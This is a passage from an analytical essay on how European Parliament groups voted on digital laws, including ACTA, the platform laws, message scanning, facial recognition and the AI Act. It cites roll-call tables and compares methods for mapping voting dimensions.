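The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was a treaty meant to strengthen enforcement of intellectual property rights. Critics objected to its rules on medical and seed patents, which they thought would harm developing countries, and to its measures against online piracy. The Parliament dealt with the treaty three times. In March 2010 it adopted a resolution supporting the treaty, but the liberals and the left outvoted the EPP and the ECR on a proposal to cut off the internet access of people who repeatedly downloaded illegally.

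In November 2010 liberal, Socialist, Green and radical left members drafted a critical resolution, and the chamber voted on 44 amendments to it. In the closest vote, 315 to 312, members rejected making internet providers liable for their customers' copyright infringements, which would in effect have required providers to monitor traffic. The liberals sided with the left on this vote but with the centre-right on medical patents. The resolution then failed by 306 votes to 322, because some liberals and Socialists joined the EPP and the ECR in voting against it.

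Large public protests followed in late 2011 and 2012. The ECR, most of the EPP and some liberals tried to save the treaty by sending it back to committee, but a centre-left majority refused. On 4 July 2012 only 39 members voted to ratify it. Heermann argues that the protests mainly changed the position of the EPP, since a centre-left majority had already opposed the online provisions in 2010.

ACTA is his best evidence for the civil liberties explanation, because the liberals faced two kinds of intellectual property rules in the same treaty and accepted the kind that did not affect internet users.

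Net neutrality, the principle that providers should treat all internet traffic equally, is a less clear case. Parliament voted on it in 2014 as part of a telecommunications law that also ended roaming charges. Critics thought the text by the rapporteur, Pilar del Castillo Vera of the EPP, left too much room for "specialised services" with guaranteed speeds. In eight roll calls, the Socialists, liberals, Greens and radical left passed all the amendments that tightened the rules. This division does not show in the final vote, in which the chamber adopted the whole law by 534 votes to 73.

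EPP and ECR members argued that specialised services would pay for new networks and make new products possible. Greens warned of threats to equal access to information, but also of harm to start-ups. The Dutch liberal Marietje Schaake spoke in the debate about competition, innovation and an open internet, and Heermann had to take an explicit defence of freedom of expression from an article Schaake wrote in 2013. A liberal could have supported net neutrality purely to protect competition. Heermann accepts that members may use arguments about rights to cover economic motives, and votes alone cannot show which motive came first.

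Data protection is a counterexample, because the liberals sided with business on a law that protects a civil liberty. *A Text Mining Analysis of Data Protection Politics* (Ruohonen, 2023) summarises earlier research on that law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which is the EU's main privacy law. The Greens, the radical left and the Socialists tabled amendments that strengthened it, while those from the liberals, the centre-right and Eurosceptics mostly weakened it. Ruohonen's own analysis covers 1,230 questions about data protection that members put to the Commission between 1995 and 2023, and these do not follow the left–right axis. Votes on scanning private messages and on biometric surveillance concern law and order more directly.

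### The votes on the platform and data laws

Between 2021 and 2023, the Parliament voted on three large digital laws. The Digital Services Act covers illegal content, advertising and transparency on online platforms. The Digital Markets Act restricts the largest companies, designated as gatekeepers. The Data Act sets out who may use the data that connected products generate, from household devices to industrial machines.

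A single law can have two vote pages with the same title on HowTheyVote.eu. The *Digital Services Act* page with the French label "Proposition de la Commission" records the vote on the negotiating mandate, and the one labelled "Accord provisoire" records the vote on the text agreed in trilogue. The same labels distinguish the two votes on the Digital Markets Act. The table lists votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

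| Group | Markets Act mandate, December 2021 | Markets Act final, July 2022 | Services Act mandate, January 2022 | Services Act final, July 2022 | Data Act final, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 176–0–0 | 156–0–0 | 142–0–31 | 154–0–0 | 148–0–1 |
| Socialists | 141–0–1 | 131–0–0 | 139–0–1 | 129–1–0 | 114–0–0 |
| Renew | 100–0–0 | 94–0–0 | 99–0–0 | 94–0–0 | 82–0–1 |
| Greens | 71–0–0 | 67–0–0 | 66–4–1 | 67–0–0 | 63–0–0 |
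| The Left | 29–2–7 | 28–2–4 | 2–7–30 | 30–2–2 | 20–2–8 |
| ECR | 52–2–10 | 49–4–5 | 35–17–11 | 39–7–12 | 29–21–12 |
| Identity and Democracy | 43–1–25 | 33–2–21 | 23–45–0 | 1–41–14 | 0–1–46 |
| Non-attached | 30–3–3 | 30–3–1 | 24–5–6 | 25–3–2 | 25–7–3 |
| Total | 642–8–46 | 588–11–31 | 530–78–80 | 539–54–30 | 481–31–71 |

The Data Act column comes from HowTheyVote.eu's *Data Act* and shows the first-reading vote of 9 November 2023, as the European Parliament's *Data Act* (2023) confirms. Parliament had adopted its negotiating mandate on 14 March 2023 by 500 votes to 23, with 110 abstentions, according to its *Data Act* press release.

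Across all five votes, only five members of the EPP, the Socialists, Renew and the Greens voted against. A map drawn from these votes alone would put the four groups in almost the same place. Any disagreement between them must be over amendments, as it was on net neutrality.

The visible differences are at the edges of the chamber and change from law to law. Identity and Democracy, a far-right group whose parties now mostly sit with the Patriots, supported the Digital Markets Act by 33 votes to 2 in the final vote, with 21 abstentions listed by HowTheyVote.eu. On the same day it opposed the Digital Services Act by 41 to 1. None of its French members voted against that law at either stage, so the opposition came from its other national parties. On the Data Act, 46 of the group's 47 voting members abstained. The ECR mostly supported both platform laws but cast less than half its votes for the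 Data Act.

Identity and Democracy opposed strict rules on online content, although Heermann had suggested that culturally conservative parties might favour them. The laws of 2021–2023 gave nationalist parties their own civil liberties argument, freedom of speech on platforms, which the survey's scale from civil liberties to law and order does not capture well. They have kept using this argument. In October 2025, left and right clashed over freedom of expression in a debate on these laws (Agence Europe, *Between accusations of censorship and strategic autonomy, European Parliament is divided*).

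The Services Act mandate also shows that a group's position on a map can depend on how abstentions are treated. Of The Left's 39 members, 30 abstained, two voted for and seven voted against. NOMINATE and Optimal Classification normally use only votes for and against, so they would place the group near Identity and Democracy. Scoring abstentions as 0 instead places it near the middle. Six months later, The Left voted for the law by 30 to 2.

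The same problem arises with the Greens in an earlier vote. In 2020 the Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on the planned Digital Services Act and fundamental rights by 566 votes to 45, but 68 of the 69 Greens who took part abstained, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Digital Services Act and fundamental rights issues posed*. A program that drops abstentions would judge the whole group's position from one member's vote.

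Members adopted the April 2026 resolution on enforcing the Digital Markets Act by a show of hands, so the vote does not reveal whether the groups that voted together in 2022 still did.

### Why the far right can look moderate

Tyler, in *Political Conflict around Digital Regulation in the European Parliament*, applied NOMINATE to the roll calls of the 2019–2024 Parliament and examined five major digital laws, with case studies of the two platform laws and the AI Act. He found that one dimension, which combines several survey scales, was enough to describe the votes. An alliance of the EPP and the Socialists dominated, and the groups were about as united as on other subjects. Renew and the EPP, the groups that most favour free markets, drove most of the conflict.

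Tyler's most surprising finding is that the ECR and Identity and Democracy took a "moderate" position on this dimension, because they voted with members of the centre and the left. He attributes these votes to their concern for freedom of speech.

"Moderate" here describes a member's position on a one-dimensional map. Identity and Democracy voted 41 to 1 against the Digital Services Act, which was not a moderate stance on that law. A group that supports the left's amendments against the EPP and then opposes the final text with few allies does not fit well at any single point on the map. The map still has to put it somewhere, much as the Nationalist in the invented parliament ended up between the Left member and the Socialist.

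Cheysson and Fraccaroli found the same pattern in votes on all subjects. In the 2014–2019 Parliament, two far-right groups sat nearer the centre of the left–right axis than the Christian Democrats did. They warn against reading this as a move to the centre, and attribute it to far-right parties moving closer to the left on social protection and trade. Experts rate these parties an average of 6.96 out of 10 on the economic left–right scale and 9.12 on the general one.

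Concerns about free speech and economics could both influence votes, but on different laws. Many nationalist members supported the Digital Markets Act, which addresses the power of large companies, while most of Identity and Democracy opposed the Digital Services Act, which covers what platforms do with content.

*What Is the Structure of Political Contestation on Digital Policy in Europe?*, an article in the *Journal of Common Market Studies*, combines roll calls on these two laws with the groups' press releases, which contain reasons that roll calls lack. It describes the conflict as fragmented. The left-right divide plays a limited part, views on European integration sometimes matter, and progressive members occasionally side with the far right against a centre-right bloc around the EPP.

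To explain that last pattern, the article proposes a new dimension, "techno-solutionist" against "techno-pluralist". Techno-solutionism usually means the belief that technology can solve social problems, so the EPP presumably belongs on that side. The other side would contain Greens who fear the power of companies and nationalists who fear censorship. They would share a position, instead of casting the same vote for opposite reasons. But two laws from one Parliament cannot establish a lasting line of division. Members would have to divide the same way on later laws, including laws on AI.

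### The growing divide over European integration

Digital votes are a small share of the Parliament's decisions, and its voting as a whole has changed. Cheysson and Fraccaroli analysed all of the more than 32,000 public votes from 2004 to 2021 and measured how much of the variation in members' votes each of the two main dimensions explained.

| Term | European integration | Left–right |
|---|---|---|
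| 2004–2009 | 15.1% | 19.6% |
| 2009–2014 | 20.9% | 18.3% |
| 2014–2019 | 26.2% | 20.2% |
| 2019–2021 | 29.6% | 17.5% |

The divide over European integration overtook the left–right divide during the eurozone crisis and kept growing. Earlier researchers had seen a similar shift but thought it was limited to votes about the crisis. Cheysson and Fraccaroli separated those votes from the rest and found the shift in both groups.

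It is less clear what the main axis represents in the last period. Views on integration explain 48% of the variation in parties' positions on it, cultural values 43% and general left–right views 35%, and the margins of error overlap. The Socialists and the Greens moved closer together on this axis, while the EPP moved away from them to about the same place as the radical left. The EPP and the radical left hardly share a view of Europe, so the axis must combine several disagreements.

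Rosalino, Curado and Pinheiro (2025), in *Multi-polarization during the 9th European Parliament*, avoided axes altogether. They took 1,890 proposals, motions and reports from 2019–2024 and counted how many of them each pair of members had both supported. They then compared the count with what chance would produce. Their model sets the probability that member i supports text k at

p = xᵢyₖ / (1 + xᵢyₖ)

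where x reflects how often the member votes in favour and y how popular the text is. Two members get a link only if chance would produce so much joint support less than 1% of the time. A second program then looks for communities, sets of members with many links between them.

The Greens and The Left mostly stayed together in single communities, while EPP, Socialist and Renew members spread across several. Most subjects had more than two communities, so the chamber did not simply divide into left and right. In votes on the EU's powers and development, supporters and opponents of integration were clearly divided, but the ECR and Identity and Democracy formed separate communities.

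This method handles opposition from both ends of the political spectrum better than a one-dimensional map. It links members only when they vote in favour together, so members who reject the same compromise for opposite reasons are not grouped together. Its drawback is that it counts an absence the same as a vote against.

### Which disagreements are real

| Study | Votes | Method | Main lines found |
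|---|---|---|---|
| Heermann | 553 on internet policy, 1999–2014 | Optimal Classification | Civil liberties against law and order, then integration |
| Tyler | Digital laws, 2019–2024 | NOMINATE | One line that combines several |
| *What Is the Structure of Political Contestation on Digital Policy in Europe?* | The two platform laws | Roll calls and press releases | Several, varying by issue |
| Cheysson and Fraccaroli | All public votes, 2004–2021 | Principal component analysis | Integration, then left–right |
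| Rosalino and colleagues | 1,890 whole texts, 2019–2024 | Network of joint support | Several communities, varying by subject |

Heermann finds that European integration was the second most important line of division in 2009–2014, while Cheysson and Fraccaroli find that it was the most important. This is the only term after the eurozone crisis began that both studies cover. They can both be right, because Heermann studies internet policy, which supplied only 4% of that term's roll calls, while Cheysson and Fraccaroli study votes on all subjects.

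Cheysson and Fraccaroli's results raise another doubt about Heermann's conclusion, because the importance of culture in his internet votes may reflect how the whole Parliament was voting. Across all subjects in 2009–2014, cultural values explained 50% of parties' positions on Cheysson and Fraccaroli's left–right axis, and economic views explained 43%. In 2004–2009 economic views explained more, by 45% to 32%, so a cultural line in the internet votes would have set them apart from other votes, but Heermann's evidence for such a line is weakest in that term.

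The change in the liberals' position is probably real. In the last term Heermann studied, they chose the Socialists over the EPP almost four times out of five, whereas Tyler puts Renew beside the EPP as a main source of conflict. Emmanuel Macron's party had become the group's largest member in 2019. The subjects of the votes had also changed, from ACTA and net neutrality, which were largely about what rights holders and telecoms companies could do to internet users, to laws that put duties on companies. By Heermann's reasoning, liberals should side with the left on users' freedoms and with the centre-right on costs to business. The privacy regulation fits this pattern, because liberals tried to weaken it while they were voting with the left on ACTA and net neutrality. A forecast for a new digital law should therefore start from what the law regulates, not from the liberals' general voting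 record on technology.

The dispute over whether there is one line of division or several is partly a matter of wording. Tyler's single dimension reflects several ideological scales at once, which is close to saying that different parts of a law bring out different disagreements. The two accounts do conflict on whether digital policy fits the Parliament's existing divisions, as Tyler concludes, or needs an axis of its own. Their agreement on the far right should not count as two independent findings, because both concern the same Parliament, both cover the platform laws, and their questions are worded almost identically.

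Rosalino and colleagues' finding of a fragmented centre is compatible with Tyler's dominant alliance, because Tyler looks at groups voting together, while Rosalino and colleagues use a network of joint support among individual members. The EPP and the Socialists can agree on most final texts even if their members fall into different communities in the network.

Members' speeches are another reason for caution about applying any of these lines to AI. Teruel Sanchis's *Digi Left-Right* compares the language of those speeches with positions estimated from members' votes. When discussing "digital" matters, members on the left emphasise welfare and collective themes, while those on the right talk about markets and enterprise. The study found no consistent ideological pattern for artificial intelligence.

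## Votes on surveillance and privacy

The EPP, the Socialists, Renew and the Greens were almost united on the platform laws and the Data Act. They split on surveillance, so nationalist members can decide the result. Heermann's finding that civil liberties divided members over internet policy suggests such a split, but he expected culturally conservative parties to side with law and order. In 2026, many nationalists instead voted for privacy on a law about searching private messages for child abuse material. An earlier case, from 2023, concerned live facial recognition by the police.

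### The rules on scanning messages

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic messages. Since 2021 a temporary regulation has made an exception that allows, but does not require, email and messaging companies to search their users' messages for child sexual abuse material. The simplest method compares images with digital fingerprints of pictures that investigators have already identified. Other software is designed to detect new images, or conversations in which an adult is grooming a child, but it makes more mistakes.

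The exception was due to expire on 3 April 2026. The Commission proposed extending it to April 2028, because the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the permanent law it had proposed in 2022. Supporters argued that without an extension, companies would have to stop searching and the police would lose a main source of reports. Opponents, who call the scheme "Chat Control", objected that the software searches everyone's messages, not only those of suspects. The rapporteur was Birgit Sippel, a German Socialist.

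### The votes of 11 March 2026

A motion to reject the extension failed by 172 votes to 435. The Greens and The Left cast 82 of the votes in favour, just under half, and every other group cast at least one. Parliament then voted 540 to 21 to limit scanning to material already known to be illegal, and 488 to 92 to bring the end date forward to April 2027. EU Matrix interprets the shorter period as a way to keep pressure on the negotiators of the permanent law.

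Two other amendments split the usual majority. The first allowed companies to scan only the messages of people whom a judicial authority had identified on reasonable suspicion. It passed by 235 votes to 203, with 174 abstentions. The second would have ruled out any weakening of end-to-end encryption, which makes a message readable only to its sender and recipient. It failed by 270 votes to 325.

The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The figures are counts of names in the European Parliament's roll-call lists for 11 March and for 26 March, when the file returned.

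| Group | Suspects only, 11 March | Encryption, 11 March | Whole text, 11 March | Greens' amendment 34, 26 March | Whole text, 26 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 5–149–3 | 16–147–2 | 155–1–7 | 7–157–3 | 22–137–5 |
| Socialists | 12–21–80 | 4–110–0 | 113–2–1 | 79–26–4 | 95–8–2 |
| Renew | 26–8–32 | 30–35–1 | 54–11–4 | 52–15–0 | 33–29–6 |
| Greens | 47–0–0 | 39–1–0 | 44–0–3 | 45–3–0 | 3–33–11 |
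| The Left | 42–0–1 | 1–29–2 | 25–18–0 | 36–1–0 | 4–33–0 |
| ECR | 72–1–2 | 76–0–0 | 40–9–24 | 18–55–1 | 27–12–35 |
| Patriots | 11–12–39 | 62–0–0 | 22–25–14 | 31–45–7 | 40–19–24 |
| Sovereign Nations | 5–9–10 | 24–0–0 | 1–16–8 | 21–1–5 | 0–24–3 |
| Non-attached | 15–3–7 | 18–3–4 | 4–21–2 | 18–3–4 | 4–16–6 |
| Total | 235–203–174 | 270–325–9 | 458–103–63 | 307–306–24 | 228–311–92 |

The ECR cast more votes for the suspects clause than any other group. The ECR, the Greens and The Left together cast 161 of the 235 votes in favour. Only 11 Patriots voted for it, and 39 abstained. The clause passed, but it would have failed by 235 votes to 283 if the 80 Socialists who abstained had joined the EPP in voting against it.

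On encryption, the nationalist groups were far more united than the defenders of civil liberties. All voting members of the ECR, the Patriots and Sovereign Nations supported the amendment, as did 39 of 40 Greens. EU Matrix describes the vote as digital rights advocates and sovereigntists against the two largest centrist groups. The Left's vote complicates this description. The group had just voted unanimously for the suspects clause, apart from one abstention, but it opposed the encryption amendment by 29 to 1. If those 29 members had voted in favour, the amendment would have passed by 299 to 296.

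The roll call does not record why members voted as they did. The amendment would have added a recital, a paragraph in the preamble that guides how courts read a law but creates no duty by itself. Its opponents may therefore have seen little to gain from it. Nearly all the nationalists and no Greens supported the two other recital amendments put to a vote that day, numbers 10 and 12, which failed by 195 to 424 and 201 to 413. Members of The Left may have treated all three as part of a right-wing package.

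The Parliament then adopted the amended text by 458 votes to 103, with 63 abstentions. The EPP had lost on the suspects clause but still voted for the text by 155 to 1. The text was only a mandate for talks with the Council, and the EPP may have expected negotiators to drop the clause.

### The rejection on 26 March

The file returned to the chamber 15 days later, eight days before the exception expired. The European Parliament's *Résultats des votes* (2026) lists a provisional agreement with the Council for the anti-corruption law that members voted on just before, but none for the scanning rules. So members were again choosing between rival clauses.

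Four amendments concerned the conditions for scanning, in the same provision as the suspects clause. The Socialists and Renew tabled one jointly. Renew asked for a separate vote on the word "known", which would have let members accept the rest of the amendment without limiting scanning to known material. The vote on that word never took place because the rest of the amendment failed by 303 to 314. The Greens tabled the other three. Members rejected amendment 35 by 210 to 312, but adopted amendment 36 by 325 to 298 and amendment 34 by 307 to 306.

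Amendment 34 passed by one vote. Corrections that members filed afterwards would have made the result 308 to 307. The Socialists, Renew, the Greens and The Left cast 212 votes for it, and it would have failed without another 70 from the three nationalist groups. But those three groups cast more votes against it, 101. France's Rassemblement National and Hungary's Fidesz opposed it, while Spain's Vox, the Dutch Party for Freedom and the Sweden Democrats supported it. Brothers of Italy and Poland's Law and Justice had backed the suspects clause on 11 March, but this time they voted with the EPP.

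The EPP won the dispute over how long the exception should last. A Socialist and Renew amendment on the end date failed by 304 to 306, with 45 Greens voting against it. The EPP's own version then passed by 344 to 236. The resulting text combined the Greens' conditions with the EPP's clause on duration, and the chamber rejected it by 228 to 311, with 92 abstentions.

The defenders of privacy did not have enough votes to defeat the extension alone. The EPP cast 137 of the 311 votes against, more than the Greens, The Left, the ECR, the Patriots and Sovereign Nations combined (121). The Greens and The Left had wanted to reject the extension from the start. The EPP had wanted to extend the exception, but it opposed both of the Greens' successful amendments and probably preferred no law to one with those limits. The Socialists, with 95 votes in favour, were the only group that backed the text by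 a wide margin.

Some members may also have been confused about what they were voting on. After the session, 24 of them filed corrections to their votes. Ten Polish EPP members who had voted against the text said they had meant to support it. With all the corrections, the result would have been 231 to 306.

### The revival in July

According to n-tv's *EU-Parlament stimmt nun doch für umstrittene Chatkontrolle* (2026), the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola of the EPP, put the file back on the agenda after the rejection, a step the article called as controversial as the scanning itself. Stan (2026), in *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill*, described a chaotic vote under a rarely used procedure.

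On 9 July members voted 314 to 276 against the rules, according to *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0* (Breyer, 2026). Patrick Breyer, a former member for Germany's Pirate Party, is a leading opponent of the scheme. The rules survived because stopping them took 361 votes, a majority of all members, as *Keine Mehrheit für die Chatkontrolle* (Tageblatt, 2026) reported. That threshold applies at second reading, so the Council must have gone ahead with its own version after the March rejection. The opponents were 47 votes short, but their majority would have been enough at first reading.

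The official record shows that the Parliament rejected the measure once in March, on the 26th, not twice as Breyer writes. On 11 March, members voted down the motion to reject it and adopted a restricted version.

Parliament did change the Council's text, mainly by excluding end-to-end encrypted chats from message scanning, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026). The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) describes the outcome as support for a more limited exception. Amendments faced the same threshold, so support for the exclusion must have risen from 270 votes in March to at least 361. The groups other than the EPP and the Socialists had 368 seats in June, so some members of the two largest groups almost certainly changed sides. According to Stan, the exclusion satisfied neither camp. It protects encrypted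 services but lets companies continue searching unencrypted messages without suspicion, which the 11 March clause would have ended.

Tageblatt reported that the exception was back in force until 2028. Strictly, a text that Parliament amends at second reading becomes law only if the Council accepts every amendment. Otherwise, the two institutions have to negotiate a joint text.

### Live facial recognition in 2023

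The earlier case arose from the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021. The proposal banned the police from using real-time remote biometric identification, which means scanning people in a public place, usually their faces, and matching them against a database as they pass. It made exceptions for finding missing children and other victims, preventing an imminent attack and tracing people suspected of serious crimes. In October 2021 the Parliament called for a ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces, in a non-binding resolution that passed by 377 votes to 248. In 2023 its committees removed the exceptions from the AI Act.

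The EPP tried to restore the exceptions to the facial recognition ban in the full chamber. It argued that the police should have a tool that could find an abducted child or stop a terrorist. The two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei of the Socialists and Dragoș Tudorache of Renew, defended the full ban, which the Greens and The Left had long campaigned for. Opponents of the exceptions pointed out that a system looking for one face has to scan every face. They also feared that people would stay away from demonstrations, that errors would fall more heavily on some ethnic groups, and that cameras installed for rare emergencies would be used for other purposes. On 14 June 2023 members rejected the EPP's amendment, then adopted the negotiating mandate by 499 votes to 28.

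The final law is much closer to the EPP's position than to the mandate. National governments wanted the exceptions, and the Parliament's negotiators conceded them in the trilogue. The AI Act allows the police to use live identification for three purposes:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
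- locating suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Under the AI Act, a court or an independent authority must approve in advance each police use of real-time biometric identification in public spaces. In urgent cases the police may start first but must request approval within 24 hours. Each member state must also pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions to the Act's ban on the technology. Parliament accepted this compromise as part of the whole Act in March 2024.

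### Would the alliance last?

In both cases the EPP lost a vote on a surveillance clause and later got much of what it wanted, because the Council was on its side. The 2023 ban became a ban with exceptions, and the scanning exception that Parliament rejected in March 2026 came back in July without the suspects clause. A group that can win only amendments has little influence over the outcome of a trilogue or second reading.

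In 2023 the Socialists, Renew, the Greens and The Left held about 350 of the 705 seats, so they could defeat the EPP with few votes from the right. Since the 2024 election they have held 311 of about 720, and some Socialists and Renew members side with the EPP on child protection. On Amendment 34, the defenders of privacy won only because 70 members of nationalist groups voted with them. The alliance between the left and the nationalist right matters because of the current distribution of seats, and the 2023 vote is weak evidence that it will last.

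The Socialists, the Greens and The Left joined the Patriots and Sovereign Nations to pass an amendment to the March 2026 resolution on the European Ombudsman, by 291 votes to 201. The amendment criticised the Commission for a lack of transparency in drafting its child abuse legislation. The EPP and Renew opposed it. The amendment had no effect because the chamber then rejected the whole resolution.

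Outside surveillance, the nationalist groups agree with the Greens and The Left on very little. Earlier in the sitting of 26 March, the Parliament voted to open negotiations on the law about returning migrants. No member of the ECR, the Patriots or Sovereign Nations voted against, and no member of the Greens or The Left voted in favour. The two sides had also split over openness two weeks before, when the three nationalist groups backed 14 amendments to the resolution on access to EU documents, mostly to call for closer scrutiny of public money for campaign groups. The Greens and The Left joined the EPP, the Socialists and Renew to defeat all 14.

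They also disagree on surveillance itself when they vote on a whole law. On 11 March the Greens supported the amended scanning rules by 44 to 0, while the Patriots split three ways. On 26 March the Greens opposed them by 33 to 3, and the Patriots supported them by 40 to 19. Sovereign Nations was the only nationalist group to oppose the rules consistently. An alliance that splits on final votes can narrow a law or help reject it, but it cannot pass one of its own.

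The Greens, The Left, the ECR, the Patriots and Sovereign Nations together had 291 members in June 2026, about 70 short of a majority of the chamber. To win, they need either abstentions in the centre, as with the suspects clause, or the support of a large part of the Socialists and Renew, as with amendment 34. They may soon have another chance to find those votes, because the permanent law on child abuse material has yet to reach a final vote and, if the Council accepts the July text, the exception will expire in 2028, a year before the next European election.

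## How the groups have voted on AI

Votes on AI have been less close than those on message scanning, where a few dozen nationalist members could decide the result. In each of the seven votes below, held between 2021 and 2026, the text won at least 455 votes and had the support of the EPP, the Socialists and Renew. The groups to their left and right changed position repeatedly.

Each cell gives a group's votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The bracketed figures for the 2023 mandate come from the European Parliament's record of the committee vote on 11 May 2023, which ended 83–7–12. They are a reasonable guide to the plenary vote a month later because the full Parliament adopted the committee's text unchanged, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). For the Digital Omnibus mandate, the table shows only the positions that can be deduced from the total and the same day's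 amendment votes.

| | AI for consumers | AI in a digital age | AI Act mandate | AI Act | Copyright and generative AI | Council of Europe convention | Digital Omnibus mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2021 | May 2022 | June 2023 | March 2024 | 10 March 2026 | 11 March 2026 | 26 March 2026 |
| Kind of text | Resolution | Resolution | Negotiating mandate | Law | Resolution | Consent to a treaty | Negotiating mandate |
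| Total | 571–17–105 | 495–34–102 | 499–28–93 | 523–46–49 | 460–71–88 | 455–101–74 | 569–45–23 |
| EPP | 160–0–15 | 155–0–0 | (26–2–1) | 153–1–4 | 151–9–3 | 164–0–0 | For |
| Socialists | 142–0–1 | 132–0–1 | (23–0–0) | 129–0–1 | 119–3–0 | 116–0–0 | For |
| Renew | 93–0–3 | 95–1–0 | (14–0–3) | 80–2–7 | 62–1–4 | 69–0–0 | For |
| Greens | 1–5–67 | 63–0–2 | (11–0–0) | 58–6–0 | 40–0–7 | 47–0–0 | – |
| The Left | 25–4–8 | 0–26–8 | (0–4–2) | 4–21–4 | 34–0–4 | 42–0–1 | – |
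| ECR | 49–4–8 | 3–0–51 | (3–1–1) | 38–8–13 | 33–25–15 | 3–11–63 | – |
| Identity and Democracy | 69–2–1 | 22–2–34 | (4–0–5) | 41–1–11 | | | |
| Patriots | | | | | 1–17–46 | 0–56–7 | – |
| Sovereign Nations | | | | | 2–16–4 | 0–25–0 | – |
| Non-attached | 32–2–2 | 25–5–6 | (2–0–0) | 20–7–9 | 18–0–5 | 14–9–3 | – |

### What a yes meant

Only some of these votes asked members to support stricter rules. In 2021 members endorsed a non-binding general programme to encourage innovation and make AI respect fundamental rights, consumer protection and data security by default (HowTheyVote.eu, *Digital future of Europe*). In 2022 they noted that the EU had fallen behind China and the United States and endorsed the ambition, also non-binding, that it should set global standards for AI (HowTheyVote.eu, *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*).

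The two votes on the AI Act tightened the law. A yes vote in June 2023 sent the Parliament's negotiators into the trilogue with a text that banned some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and gave companies duties that increased with the risk. SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) lists the text's aims, from human oversight to environmental wellbeing. A yes vote in March 2024 approved the compromise with national governments. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the compromise's main points as safeguards on general-purpose AI, limits on police use of biometric identification, bans on social scoring and manipulation, and a right for consumers to complain and receive explanations.

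On 10 March 2026, members who voted yes supported more regulation, though only in a resolution. Members judged current copyright law insufficient for licensing protected works to generative AI companies and recommended an additional legal framework, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*.

The next day the Parliament voted to consent to the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty that commits its parties to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members. The vote allowed the EU to join the convention in its own name, as HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* explains. In a consent vote members cannot amend the text, only accept or reject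 it.

The mandate for the Digital Omnibus loosened some parts of the AI Act and tightened others, so members who wanted weaker rules and members who wanted stronger ones could both find a reason to vote for it. It postponed the rules for listed high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law to 2 August 2028. It also allowed lighter duties for products such as medical devices and toys. Members added a ban on apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release. They also wanted the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to supervise AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines, according to the Legislative Observatory, the Parliament's database of legislative files.

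### The right in 2024 and 2026

In March 2024 the ECR supported the AI Act by 38 votes to 8, and Identity and Democracy supported it by 41 to 1. The Left opposed it by 21 to 4. Two years later The Left backed the convention by 42 to 0, with one abstention. No member of the Patriots or Sovereign Nations voted for the convention, and 81 of their 88 voting members voted against it. In the ECR, 63 of 77 abstained. The EPP, the Socialists, Renew and the Greens cast 396 votes, all in favour.

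The other columns make it doubtful that the right had turned against AI rules, although these two votes alone suggest it. The right supported the 2021 resolution. In 2022 only three ECR members voted for the report on AI in a digital age and 51 abstained, as did most of Identity and Democracy. In the 2023 committee vote, four Identity and Democracy members voted in favour and five abstained. The right's support for the AI Act was therefore a return to its earlier position after two years of hesitation.

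Part of the change since 2024 comes from the groups' membership, since Identity and Democracy's parties are now divided between the Patriots and Sovereign Nations. But France's Rassemblement National was a major far-right party in both Parliaments, and it changed its vote. In 2024 only one French member abstained on the AI Act and Identity and Democracy cast only one vote against it, so at most two of the group's French members who voted did not support it. In 2026 French members cast 21 votes against the convention. None came from the EPP, the Socialists, Renew, the Greens or The Left, so most must have come from the Rassemblement National.

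The kind of text explains more of the difference in votes. The AI Act regulated products and their uses, and by 2024 it included the exceptions for police use of live facial recognition that national governments had demanded. Those exceptions probably made the law easier to accept for parties that favour strong policing. The convention contained nothing comparable for them. Approving it meant letting the EU join a human rights treaty, and the Patriots oppose further integration, so their vote may have had more to do with the EU's powers than with AI.

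The other votes of that month support this reading. On the copyright resolution, one day earlier, the largest part of the ECR voted in favour and most of the Patriots abstained. Fifteen days after the convention, most nationalist members voted for the Digital Omnibus mandate, as can be inferred from the vote totals. In one amendment vote earlier that day, 430 members of the EPP, the Socialists, Renew, the Greens and The Left took part, and the total number voting hardly changed, from 638 in that vote to 637 in the final one. Even if all 430 backed the mandate, the other 139 of its 569 votes must have come from the nationalist groups and the non-attached. About 25 non-attached members were present, so at least 114 of some 183 nationalists voted in favour. The true figure is probably higher, since most of The Left opposed the same law in June.

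Another vote suggests that the right now wants lighter duties for companies. If a company judges that its system is not high-risk, although the system belongs to a listed category, Article 6(4) of the AI Act requires it to document that judgement and register the system. The Commission proposed changing this provision, and the committee's amendment 36 deleted the change. The chamber adopted the amendment by 444 votes to 176, and the ECR, the Patriots and Sovereign Nations cast 163 of the votes against. Many of the parties in these groups had voted for the Act. That doesn't prove they supported every article, but they had at least accepted these duties.

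These explanations are compatible, since a party that wants fewer duties for companies and no new powers for the EU has reasons to support the Omnibus and reject the convention. The explanations fit less well with the right's support for the AI Act, which imposed many new duties. *Biometric surveillance ban upheld as EU Parliament adopts AI Act*, a 2023 article in the magazine The European Conservative, recorded criticisms that the Act would strangle innovation and that it threatened civil liberties. Concern for innovation is a reason for less regulation, while concern for civil liberties is often a reason for more, at least of the state. A party with both concerns could vote either way on a compromise, perhaps depending on its clauses.

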